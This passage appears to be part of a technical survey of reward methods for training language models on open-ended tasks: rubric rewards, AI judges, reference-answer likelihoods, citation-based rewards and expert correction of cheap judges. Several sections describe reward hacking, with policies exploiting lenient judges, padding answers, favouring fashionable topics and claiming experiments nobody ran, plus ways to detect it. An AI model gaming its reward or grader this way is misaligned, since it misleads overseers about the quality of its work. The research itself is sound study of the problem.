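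A smaller experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The policy was trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark out of ten, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
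| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone accounted for 7.8 of the 12 points between the top and bottom rows. The headline figure of 31% therefore compares rubrics with the weakest alternative. GPT-4o-mini judged both the training and the HealthBench test, so some of the gain there may come from answers that suit this judge. The GPQA-Diamond result is less exposed to this problem because the test has an answer key.

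Simplifying the rubrics had little effect on performance. The HealthBench score stayed at 37.2% when Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria that describe mistakes to avoid, and rose to 38.8% when they removed the labels that mark some criteria as more important than others. They suggest that useful criteria about mistakes are hard for a model to write because it must anticipate how answers will go wrong.

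### Two checks by human experts

Research plans are a harder case than medical questions because finding out whether a plan works can take months. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) took its grading criteria from published papers. One model read each paper and wrote a research goal and 15 criteria for a good plan, and another model kept the best ten. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters then wrote plans without seeing the criteria, and a frozen copy of the same model graded them using the criteria. The grader has information from the paper that the planner lacks, so using the same model for both roles is less circular than it sounds.

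The grader counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan violated none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. In a test with a smaller policy, training with both the specific criteria and the guidelines raised the share of criteria met from 12.0% to 29.7%. Training with only one of the two raised it to about 20%.

The reward was the share of criteria met, minus a penalty if the plan exceeded 750 words. In early trials without the limit, plans grew much longer. A longer plan is more likely to touch on each criterion, and AI judges also tend to score longer answers higher.

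Twenty-five machine learning experts compared the model's plans from before and after training for 100 research goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the average mark rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of ten. They rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. But the trained model won only 44% of comparisons on which plan was clearer to carry out, and 36% on which was more feasible.

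The grader did not detect this problem. As training went on, it scored the plans higher on cost and effort, while a stronger outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored them lower. After about 120 training steps, the two models' overall scores also diverged, and the later plans contained superfluous details. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. The experts' preferences are good evidence that the plans became more useful to read, but nobody carried them out.

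*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) applied rubrics to finished experiments. Its task space, Replica, contains 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. In each task, an agent has an hour and a seventh of a GPU to reproduce a hidden figure from a paper, on a smaller scale if necessary. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the hidden figure. The rubrics cover resemblance to the figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness of the experiment, use of the computing budget, and scientific integrity.

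The judge is GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. It has the original figure and ten minutes to inspect the agent's work, including by re-running the code. It scores each of the five areas from 0 to 1, and the reward is the average of these scores across three separate judgments. The judge also estimates how much each of the agent's turns contributed, so that more useful turns get more of the credit.

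The team used this reward to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that directs Codex as a tool. According to the judge, Faraday outperformed both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of the held-out tasks from other sciences.

Falck and colleagues then asked researchers to rank some of the same rollouts. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If there are no ties, two rankings put a fraction (1 + τ) / 2 of the pairs in the same order.

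| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two runs of a judge with the same prompt for every task | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two researchers | 0.30 | 65% |
| The rubric judge and a researcher | 0.19 | 60% |
| The same-prompt judge and a researcher | 0.15 | 58% |

The rubric made the judge much more consistent but only slightly increased its agreement with the researchers. The team had chosen tasks on which the two judges disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher. Consistency still helps in training because it leaves less noise for GRPO to amplify. Averaging three verdicts from the rubric judge reduced noise as much as averaging eight from the other judge.

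In a separate comparison, the researchers preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases. The team acknowledges that this doesn't show researchers would prefer Faraday on average, because it had picked cases in which the judge strongly favored Faraday.

### Lenient judges, strict judges and the wording of criteria

AI judges make systematic errors that differ from model to model. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with human verdicts on 100 applications of a criterion. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave credit in 25 cases where people didn't, and never made the opposite mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly gave credit once and wrongly withheld it 18 times. The people could see the judges' verdicts, so the true disagreement may be larger.

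Leniency can do harm when it applies only to a particular kind of flaw. A rollout with that flaw then scores as well as one without it, and if the flaw also makes another criterion easier to satisfy, training will reinforce the flaw. Leniency that raised every rollout's score by the same amount would do no harm, because GRPO subtracts the group's average.

Rubrics help here by giving the judge less to work out. A judge asked whether an answer gives an accurate explanation has to determine what is accurate, while the criterion that it "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" contains the fact to look for. Judges agreed better with the reference judge on the more explicit criteria (an average kappa of 0.72, against 0.61 on vaguer ones), although the comparison included only 59 verdicts on the vaguer criteria.

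Gunjal and colleagues found a similar benefit when they showed judges a good medical answer next to a deliberately worsened version. A rubric helped judges of every size pick the good answer. Small judges gained the most, so a developer can save money by using a cheaper judge with a good rubric. But deliberate damage is probably easier to spot than the difference between two decent rollouts.

### Open questions and narrow questions

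Rubric criteria can be precise only when the question has a reasonably definite answer. Zhang and colleagues give "explain machine learning" as an example of a question with too many good answers to list. A rubric for it ends up with vague criteria that judges apply inconsistently. In the study's data, disagreement between judges rose from 12.1% on the questions with the least varied answers to 17.6% on those with the most varied.

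A model can rewrite the question more narrowly, but it often makes the question look specific by referring to a guideline or document that doesn't exist. The model writing the rubric then has no facts to put into the criteria, so it tends to test whether the answer refuses to respond. In every rollout the policy tries to help and fails, so the scores are all equal and it has nothing to learn from them.

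In one example, a user asked what testosterone level is safe for men. The narrowed version asked for the upper limit in the Endocrine Society's 2018 guideline. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so the rubric gave them all the same score. The society did publish a testosterone guideline that year, so the answers seem to have failed because the question required one obscure number, not because the source was invented.

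Zhang and colleagues instead collect key points from several strong models' answers and build a scenario around one or two of those points. In their version of the testosterone question, a sports doctor finds an unusually high level in an Olympic powerlifter. Ten of the 13 criteria for this scenario separated better answers from worse ones. These included whether the answer considered natural causes and outside sources of the hormone.

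They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with each approach and tested it on the hard prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers.

| Training | ArenaHard score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 71.0 |
| Rubrics for the original questions | 68.6 |
| Rubrics for scenarios without key points | 73.6 |
| Rubrics for scenarios with key points | 76.5 |

Rubric training on the original open questions left the model slightly worse than no reinforcement learning. The full method also depended on a filter that kept only questions where the untrained policy met between 20% and 50% of the criteria. Without the filter, the score fell to 69.7. A criterion gives GRPO no training signal if every rollout passes it or every rollout fails it, so a fixed rubric gradually stops distinguishing between rollouts as the policy improves.

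Rewriting the questions also changes the task. A man might want to know what level is safe for him, but the policy trains only on the rewritten question about an Olympic powerlifter. Some of the skill seems to carry over, because the model gained an average of 6.3 points across three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning that were unlike its training data. But the rubric follows the intended objective more closely partly because the developer has replaced the original questions with ones that suit rubrics.

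### What happens to qualities the rubric leaves out

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways a rubric reward can go wrong. The judge can misapply a criterion, or it can apply every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something important.

To measure the judge's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. Every 25 steps, a panel of three newer models applied the same rubrics to the policy's answers. Among the criteria for which the policy had just begun to get credit, they calculated the share, by weight, that all three rejected.

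| Judge during training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Most of the new credit the policy was getting from the weaker judge by the end was therefore undeserved. In the medical run with this judge, HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their improvement by step 450. The judge's mistakes were usually that it accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted something on a related topic. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

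A stronger judge didn't solve the problem of omissions. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three judges to compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. AI judges' usual bias towards long answers can't explain the reversal, because the trained model's answers were longer.

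The contents of the rubrics probably explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% depended on whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided something undesirable. Even in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, the split is 76% to 22%. Listing the facts that should appear in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead.

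This evidence is limited because nobody varied the balance of criteria to see whether the answers improved, each setting had only one training run, and AI judges gave all the verdicts. In the research-plan study, human experts preferred the trained model. This may be because its reward limited length and checked each relevant passage for flaws, but the subject and the graders were also different. Even those plans became more complicated than the experts liked.

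Finer criteria therefore bring the reward closer to the intended objective when quality mostly consists of including the right things. They don't help with a quality that nobody has listed, because its weight is zero however many criteria the rubric has. Each added criterion also rewards the policy for writing something that meets it, even when doing so makes the unlisted quality worse.

### Searching for the criterion an answer fails

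One response to omissions is not to fix the list in advance. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, train a second model, the critic, to find the weak point of each answer. The critic reads the answer and proposes one criterion that the answer probably fails. An outside check then settles the matter. If the answer does fail, the critic gets the reward, and if it passes, the policy does. In symbols, the aim is

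$$\max_{\pi_g} \; \min_{\pi_c} \; \mathbb{E}[R(s,a,c)]$$

where $\pi_g$ is the policy, $\pi_c$ the critic, $s$ the request, $a$ the answer and $c$ the proposed criterion. $R$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

In a weighted average, good points can make up for bad ones. A biography with 19 true claims and one false claim, all weighted equally, scores 0.95. In RLAC, the same biography scores 0 if the critic picks out the false claim, and adding more true claims doesn't raise the score.

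On eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter model, RLAC reached a factual accuracy of 88.9%, compared with 86.7% for a method that checks every claim and 72.3% for training on a general reward model. RLAC needed about 77,000 checks, while the method that checks every claim needed 439,000.

These results depend on an outside check, which was Wikipedia for the biographies. For programs, one can run the test that the critic proposes. Research plans have no such check, and if an AI judge did the checking instead, the critic would also earn rewards for criteria that the answer meets but the judge marks as failed.

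### Comparing answers instead of marking them

Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than scoring either one. *Tournament Style RL* therefore bases the reward on comparisons for tasks such as stories, jokes and web design. Before training, the developers collect a small set of reference answers of varying quality and rank them. The judge compares each rollout with every reference answer, and the reward is the share of comparisons the rollout wins, so beating three out of five gives a reward of 0.6. In blind comparisons across four subjective tasks, people preferred the results to those of existing methods.

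Other methods rank the rollouts against each other. *ArenaRL* (2026) gives each of $N$ rollouts a reward of

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1}$$

with rank 0 for the best. Four rollouts always get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, whether they differ enormously or hardly at all. As *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) notes about its own version, such a reward also can't show whether the policy is improving, because the competition changes along with it.

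Comparing rollouts with fixed reference answers avoids both problems, since equally good rollouts can get equal rewards and the policy wins more often as it improves. But once the policy beats every reference answer, all its rollouts score 1 and it stops learning. The set therefore has to include answers better than the policy's own, which few people can write for specialised work. Every comparison also depends on the judge's preferences.

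### Training the judge

Developers can also train the judge itself. *J1* (2025) makes judging a verifiable task by using answers for which the correct verdict is already known. The judge reasons in writing, and reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching that verdict. The training covers requests with and without answer keys. To address position bias, where the verdict depends on which answer the judge sees first, *J1* also trains versions that score one answer at a time.

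*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a judge of this kind as the reward and calls the approach RLLM (reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model). It reports that policies trained this way did better than those trained with a conventional reward model or a rule-based check on mathematics, physics and open-ended requests. A written argument can help a judge recognise a correct solution that a simple rule would reject because of its notation.

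The known verdicts are easiest to get for pairs that clearly differ, like those used to train R1's reward model, so a judge that matches them may still be poor at close calls. A more accurate judge may not train a better policy, either. In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments, the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test but usually trained worse policies.

### Judging each step by where it leads

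A single mark for a long answer doesn't identify the step that went wrong. DeepSeek gave up on step-level rewards partly because intermediate steps are hard to judge. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, avoid judging the step directly. They stop after step $t$, have a model complete the answer $M$ times, and ask an AI judge about each completed answer. The step counts as good if more than half of the verdicts are positive:

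$$r_t = \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[J\left(y_{1:t},\, y_{t+1:n}^{(m)}\right) = \text{positive}\right] > \frac{1}{2}\right]$$

$y_{1:t}$ is the answer up to step $t$, $y_{t+1:n}^{(m)}$ is the $m$-th continuation, and $J$ is the judge, which the researchers first calibrate on a few human ratings. $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

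Suppose a model has to explain some mathematics in an engaging way, and it writes eight continuations from each step. If the judge approves six of the eight that start after step 2, step 2 gets a 1. If it approves only four after step 3, step 3 gets a 0, because half is not a majority. Step 3 probably made the explanation duller. Labelling a five-step answer this way takes up to 40 continuations and 40 verdicts, so the researchers use the labels to train a model to score steps directly. As with panels of human raters, a majority vote averages out the judge's random errors but strengthens its systematic ones.

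The method works only where continuations are easy to generate. A tutoring conversation can't continue without a student, so the judge scores the unfinished conversation instead, which gives a noisier score. Where an answer has no clear steps, a reward model meant for complete answers scores the unfinished text.

### Repairing rubrics

Several groups published work on rubric hacking in 2026. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant a known bias in the judge so that they can see when the policy begins to exploit it, which is hard to tell when a judge has several unknown biases.

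Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel of stronger judges. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubrics' criteria. Under the weaker judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, although the training reward was still rising.

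*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that rubric rewards also rise and then decay on tasks unlike those in training. It proposes scoring a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that the policy can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. This should make any single criterion harder to exploit, but it doesn't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

Other methods change the criteria themselves. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects and repairs them before training, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. Both could catch a gap that a model can detect. If the models that write and revise the bicarbonate rubric don't identify potassium as important, a doctor has to add that criterion.

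## Reference answers and recorded outcomes as rewards

Grading with a rubric or an AI judge requires a new judgment of how good each answer is. Developers can sometimes avoid this by comparing the answer with one that an expert has already written, or by using records of what people later did, such as which scientific papers other researchers cited.

### Matching an expert's answer

A program can check an answer against a key if the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, but many exam answers are neither. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that simple rules could verify only 60.3% of the maths problems they collected, and 45.4% of questions across a wider range of subjects. If the key has "reduced cardiac output" and a student writes "the heart pumps less blood", a program that looks for the key's words will mark the answer wrong.

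A language model made the comparison instead. It reads the question, the last step of the policy's answer and the expert's answer, and decides whether the two answers match. This is a much narrower job than judging quality, and models do it consistently. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o agreed with a kappa above 0.86 on both maths and other subjects. Comparing against an expert's answer also leaves less room for the models' shared biases about what a good answer looks like.

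The reward can also reflect how confident the judge is. If the judge decides "match" with a probability of 0.9, the reward is 0.9, and if it decides "no match" with a probability of 0.7, the reward is 0.3. With one training algorithm, the policy's accuracy outside maths was 31.2% with these soft rewards and 27.3% with yes-or-no rewards. With another algorithm, soft rewards made no difference.

To save computing power, Su and colleagues trained a judge with 7 billion parameters to imitate the 72-billion-parameter one. They then compared the smaller judge with a rule that looks for the reference text in the answer. The table shows accuracy on college-level exam questions that experts wrote on many subjects.

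| Training questions | Rule as reward | 7B judge as reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 60,000 | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| 100,000 | 16.9% | 35.0% |

Longer training with the rule as the reward made the policy worse, while longer training with the judge kept improving it. The 72-billion-parameter model also graded these tests, which favours the policy trained with a judge that imitates it, but this probably doesn't explain an 18-point gap.

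### RLPR: the probability of the known answer

A developer can also drop the judge and use the policy's own probabilities. In the method that Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, propose, the policy reasons about a question and then answers it. The developer replaces its answer with the reference answer and reads off the probability that the policy gives to each token of the reference after that reasoning. If the reasoning was heading towards the right answer, these probabilities are high. The reward is their mean:

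$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t} p_t$$

where $y^*$ is the reference answer, $|y^*|$ its length in tokens and $p_t$ the probability of token $t$.

Multiplying the token probabilities would give the probability of the whole answer, but a single unlikely token, such as an unusual synonym, can then dominate the reward. Suppose an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one rollout's reasoning, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another's. The product is five times as large for the second rollout (0.0315 against 0.0063), while the mean barely changes (0.55 against 0.54). When Yu and colleagues used the product instead of the mean, accuracy on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

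Some answers are easy to guess without reasoning. RLPR therefore subtracts $r'$, the mean probability when the policy has to give the reference answer immediately:

$$\hat{r} = \min(1, \max(0,\, r - r'))$$

If $r$ is 0.54 and $r'$ is 0.40, the reward for the reasoning is 0.14. RLPR also discards questions on which all the rollouts get similar rewards, which should reduce how much GRPO amplifies tiny differences.

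The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions from subjects other than maths and compared it with models trained on other rewards.

| Reward | Average of four general tests | Average including three maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| Rule-based check | 54.7 | 52.6 |
| Trained verifier model (General Reasoner) | 54.8 | 52.0 |
| Likelihood of short reference answers (VeriFree) | 52.6 | 49.4 |
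| RLPR | 56.1 | 53.6 |

RLPR's lead over the rule-based check is small here, though it was about four points on a Llama model. Human annotators marked answers to 50 general questions, which gave a more direct test of the reward. The rule-based check ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 61% of the time, counting ties as half, and the trained verifier did so 69% of the time. The probability reward did better than both, even with a model of half a billion parameters.

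The mean token probability can be high even when the policy is unlikely to give the right answer. Suppose the reasoning lists five possible ten-token answers without choosing between them. The policy might give the right answer's first token a probability of 0.2 and then copy the other nine tokens almost with certainty. The mean would be about 0.92, although the policy gives that answer only about one time in five. In principle, a policy could learn to hedge like this when it is unsure.

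### The JEPO bound

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, start from a similar idea and call their method JEPO. They want to raise the total probability that the policy gives the known answer $a^*$ to a question $x$, averaged over every chain of reasoning $c$ it might write. There are far too many chains to add up, so JEPO raises a quantity that can never exceed the one they want:

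$$\log \pi(a^*|x) = \log \mathbb{E}_c\left[\pi(a^*|x,c)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_c\left[\log \pi(a^*|x,c)\right]$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Suppose half of the policy's chains lead to the known answer with a probability of 0.9, and the other half with a probability of 0.1. The true average is 0.5. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives only 0.30, because the logarithm falls steeply at low probabilities. JEPO's improved version averages the probabilities of several chains before taking the logarithm. With two chains at a time, the bound rises to 0.39, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of chains grows.

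Each update then makes the policy more likely to write reasoning chains that lead to the known answer, and also trains it to write out that answer after its reasoning. The second part is ordinary imitation, and it accounted for much of the improvement on long answers.

On maths problems with short answers, JEPO matched reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answer. In a harder set of problems, the program couldn't check at least 40% of the answers. JEPO did slightly better on those than training with the checker, as judged by a language model, and combining the two methods worked well on the whole set.

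On mathematical proofs, a policy trained with JEPO assigned a higher probability to the reference proofs in a test set than one trained by ordinary imitation. Tang and colleagues didn't grade the policy's own proofs, because even leading models struggle to assess them, so the result doesn't show that the policy became better at proving theorems.

### When many different answers are good

One of JEPO's comparisons shows a limit of all these methods. Training with the checker made the policy more accurate but didn't raise the probability of the reference answers in the test set. The checker accepts every equivalent way of writing an answer, so a policy can improve by writing correct answers in a different form from the reference.

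In open-ended work, alternatives to the reference answer can be different ideas, whereas in maths they are often the same answer in different notation. Suppose a clinic wants to cut its waiting times, and an expert's reference answer is to open on Saturdays. In one rollout the model reasons towards Saturday opening, and in another towards text reminders that reduce missed appointments. Reminders might work equally well or better, but reasoning about them makes "open on Saturdays" less likely, so RLPR gives the second rollout a lower reward. A judge that checks for a match would reject it too. The developer could have the judge assess whether the answer is as good as the reference, but the reward would then again depend on an opinion about quality.

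Collecting several references would help with a question that has three good answers, but not with a short story, which can be good in too many ways for a few references to cover. Someone also has to know a good answer, and writing one usually takes longer than judging one. But the expert only has to write the reference once, and training can reuse it for any number of rollouts. This saves experts time on specialised questions with a settled answer.

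### Seven hundred thousand pairs of papers

Citations are a large record of which papers researchers found useful. In March 2026, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, proposed using this record as a source of rewards, which they called Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. They formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024 on arXiv, where scientists post their work. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and appeared at about the same time. One had at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. Experts judging that many pairs at the *GDPval* average of 109 minutes each would have needed about 1.3 million hours.

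The pairs turn a question of taste into a verifiable task. A model called Scientific Judge reads both papers' titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning, and picks the paper it predicts will have more citations. GRPO trains it with a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. In the tests, the judge sees each pair in both orders and has to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives results for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters.

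| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers excluded from training | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology papers from another site | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Without this training, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test. The judge also predicts outcomes it was not trained on, so it has learned something general about which papers do well.

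The tests contain few closely matched pairs, though. In the first test, the citation gap had to be at least 32 and at least half of the higher count, so a pair with 100 and 51 citations wouldn't qualify. The conference pairs came from the best- and worst-rated tenths of submissions, and their ratings typically differed by about six points on a ten-point scale. Cortes and Lawrence found that conference reviewers could recognise weak papers but couldn't rank the good ones, and this test doesn't measure whether the judge can rank good papers any better.

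### From judging papers to proposing ideas

An idea that a policy has just written has no citations yet, so Tong and colleagues trained a judge on citation records and used its predictions as the reward. They gave the policy the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and asked for a follow-up idea in the same form. A 4-billion-parameter version of the judge, called Scientific Judge, compared every pair of ideas in a group, which takes 28 comparisons for eight ideas. Each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Because all eight ideas build on the same paper, they probably differ much less than the pairs used to test the judge.

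GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro compared ideas from before and after training and chose the winner by majority vote. The trained 30-billion-parameter policy won 81.5% of the time. But a policy trained with an ordinary Qwen model as the judge, with no training on citations, won 73.0%. Most of the improvement over an even split therefore didn't depend on the citation record.

Like the judge, the three evaluators predicted which idea would get more citations, so the comparison measures how well the policy learned to produce ideas that look citable to language models. No researcher tried out the ideas, and no human expert assessed them. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that this evaluation may not reflect the ideas' real potential.

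### How a fashionable topic wins

Citations can favor a paper on a popular topic over a better paper. In an example with invented numbers, two papers appear in the same month and the same machine learning subfield. The first is competent, and 400 later papers deal with its fashionable topic. If 5% of them cite it, it gets 20 citations. The second is excellent, but only 40 later papers deal with its topic. If 25% of them cite it, it gets 10. The gap is large enough for the pair to enter the training data with the competent paper marked as better, although researchers who knew the excellent paper's topic cited it at five times the first paper's rate.

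A judge trained on many such pairs learns to favour fashionable topics, so a policy can raise its reward by shifting its ideas towards those topics. Something like this seems to happen in one of the examples Tong and colleagues publish, which starts from a paper on financial reasoning in language models. Before training, the policy proposed a system that detects missing financial data and requests it. After training, it proposed "MarketFlow", which keeps learning from live market prices and news. All three evaluators preferred MarketFlow. Gemini's stated reasons included its "trending, scalable methodologies", and GLM-5's included its fit with current research trends. MarketFlow may still be the better idea, but being fashionable isn't evidence of that.

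Both proposals also describe successful experiments that nobody has run. An impressive result in a published abstract usually has real work behind it, so a judge can reasonably predict that such papers will attract citations. But a policy can claim the same result without doing the work. The same problem arises when a policy pads its answers because informative answers tend to be long.

### What matching removes and what it leaves

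Matching by date removes the advantage of older papers, which have had more time to collect citations. Matching by field removes most of the difference between fields where authors cite a lot and fields where they cite little. Without this matching, a judge could score well by preferring old papers in fields where authors cite a lot.

Matching does not remove differences within a subfield, such as fashion, the fame of the authors or their laboratory, and how well they promote their work. In one published example, the judge had to choose between Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models and a paper about a tool for extracting information from documents. It correctly chose the Gemini report and mentioned "brand power" in its written reasoning. The judge never sees the authors' names, but it can recognize a famous product's name in the title.

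Tong and colleagues therefore ran two stricter tests, one with pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist and the other with pairs on very similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, so the judge must rely on more than well-known names and broad subjects. But citations also determined the correct answers in these tests, so the results show that the judge can predict citations under tighter conditions, not that the more cited paper is better.

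Date matching also can't correct for late recognition. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected citations over an unlimited future, but they took the counts for the 2025 papers in July 2026, about 7 to 19 months after publication. A paper that becomes important ten years later may look like a failure in these counts. Tong and colleagues suggest modelling how citations develop over time, but this would need older papers and so reflect the tastes of an earlier period.

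### Reader engagement

For fiction, essays or journalism, the equivalent record is what readers did, such as whether they opened a piece, finished it or shared it. These data arrive within hours, and if the aim is to keep people reading, they measure success quite directly. They are weaker evidence of accuracy or depth than citations are, because anyone can click on a headline, whereas a citation usually comes from a specialist who has written a paper on a related subject.

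The online attention test used scores from Altmetric, a service that counts mentions in social media, news, blogs, patents and policy documents. A judge trained only on citations picked the paper with more attention 86.3% of the time, which hints at how much citations and online attention have in common. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge's judgment generalises. It could also mean that the judge partly learned from citations what makes a paper popular online. Altmetric scores measure attention, as Tong and colleagues note, so predicting them well doesn't show that the judge can recognise scientific quality.

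Matching would help with engagement too, but would leave similar gaps. Suppose a website publishes two stories of the same genre on the same day. It recommends one to 20,000 people, of whom 5% read it, and the other to 5,000, of whom 10% read it. The first gets 1,000 readers and the second 500. Dividing by the number of people who saw each recommendation corrects for this, but a misleading title would still raise the share who read the story. Counting how many readers finish the story would catch some misleading titles, but would favour short stories and cliffhangers. The reward model fitted to Stack Exchange upvotes failed in a similar way.

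Records of experimental outcomes come closer to what the designers want than citation counts do, because an experiment on a fashionable topic can still fail. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) describes HARPA, a system whose reward model learns from the outcomes of earlier experiments and scores new hypotheses by how testable and well grounded they are. But such records are much scarcer than citation counts, and researchers often don't publish failed experiments.

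## Getting more training from a few experts

When nobody has a reference answer or a useful record of outcomes, developers need experts to judge the policy's work. If the experts judge well but have time for only a few answers, a cheap AI judge can score the answers and the experts can correct its mistakes.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this idea on two tasks. A strong model was used in place of human experts, a much weaker model was the policy, and the judge started as a copy of the policy.

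In the first task, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories on suggested topics. Claude Opus 4.1, acting as the expert, critiqued a story in detail and then scored it out of 100. Its scores for the same story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. In the second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for an alignment research project and planned the best first experiment that one researcher could finish in about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the plans on a scale where 50 meant the work of a median alignment researcher.

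### Training, checking and correcting

The basic loop has four steps:

1. The policy trains on the cheap judge's scores.
2. Every so often, the expert grades a small sample of the policy's latest answers. If the grades have fallen, the policy has begun to over-optimise.
3. Training stops, and the expert writes critiques of fresh answers.
4. The researchers use the critiques to update the judge, and training resumes.

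Ye and Benton updated the judge in two ways. The one that needs fewer resources changes only the judge's prompt. For the stories, the strong model read ten graded examples and wrote a rubric that a weaker judge could follow. The researchers generated 20 candidate prompts this way, tested them on 800 other stories that the expert had graded, and used the best three together. After every 50 training steps, the expert graded another 100 stories to check for over-optimisation. Most of the expert's work therefore went into choosing prompts and checking for over-optimisation, and very little went into writing the judge's instructions.

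The other way is fine-tuning, which changes the judge's parameters. The judge learns to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, and it gets new examples at fixed intervals, whether or not the expert's grades have fallen. For the stories, the smallest version began with 3,000 graded examples and added 1,500 every 500 steps. The largest began with 20,000 and added 10,000 every 800 steps.

### How much the cheap judge achieved

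To compare these methods, Ye and Benton used performance gap recovered (PGR), a measure that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. It is the share of the improvement possible with full expert rewards that a cheaper method achieves:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{score with the cheaper method} - \text{starting score}}{\text{score with full expert rewards} - \text{starting score}}$$

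Training on the expert's own scores, with no cheap judge, took on the order of 100,000 graded answers. This training raised the expert's average score by 39 points for the stories and 18 points for the plans. A method that raised the stories' score by 13.7 points would therefore have a PGR of 35%.

| Source of the reward | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided weak judge | 8% | 39% |
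| Judge with updated prompts | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned judge, smaller versions | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned judge, largest version | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

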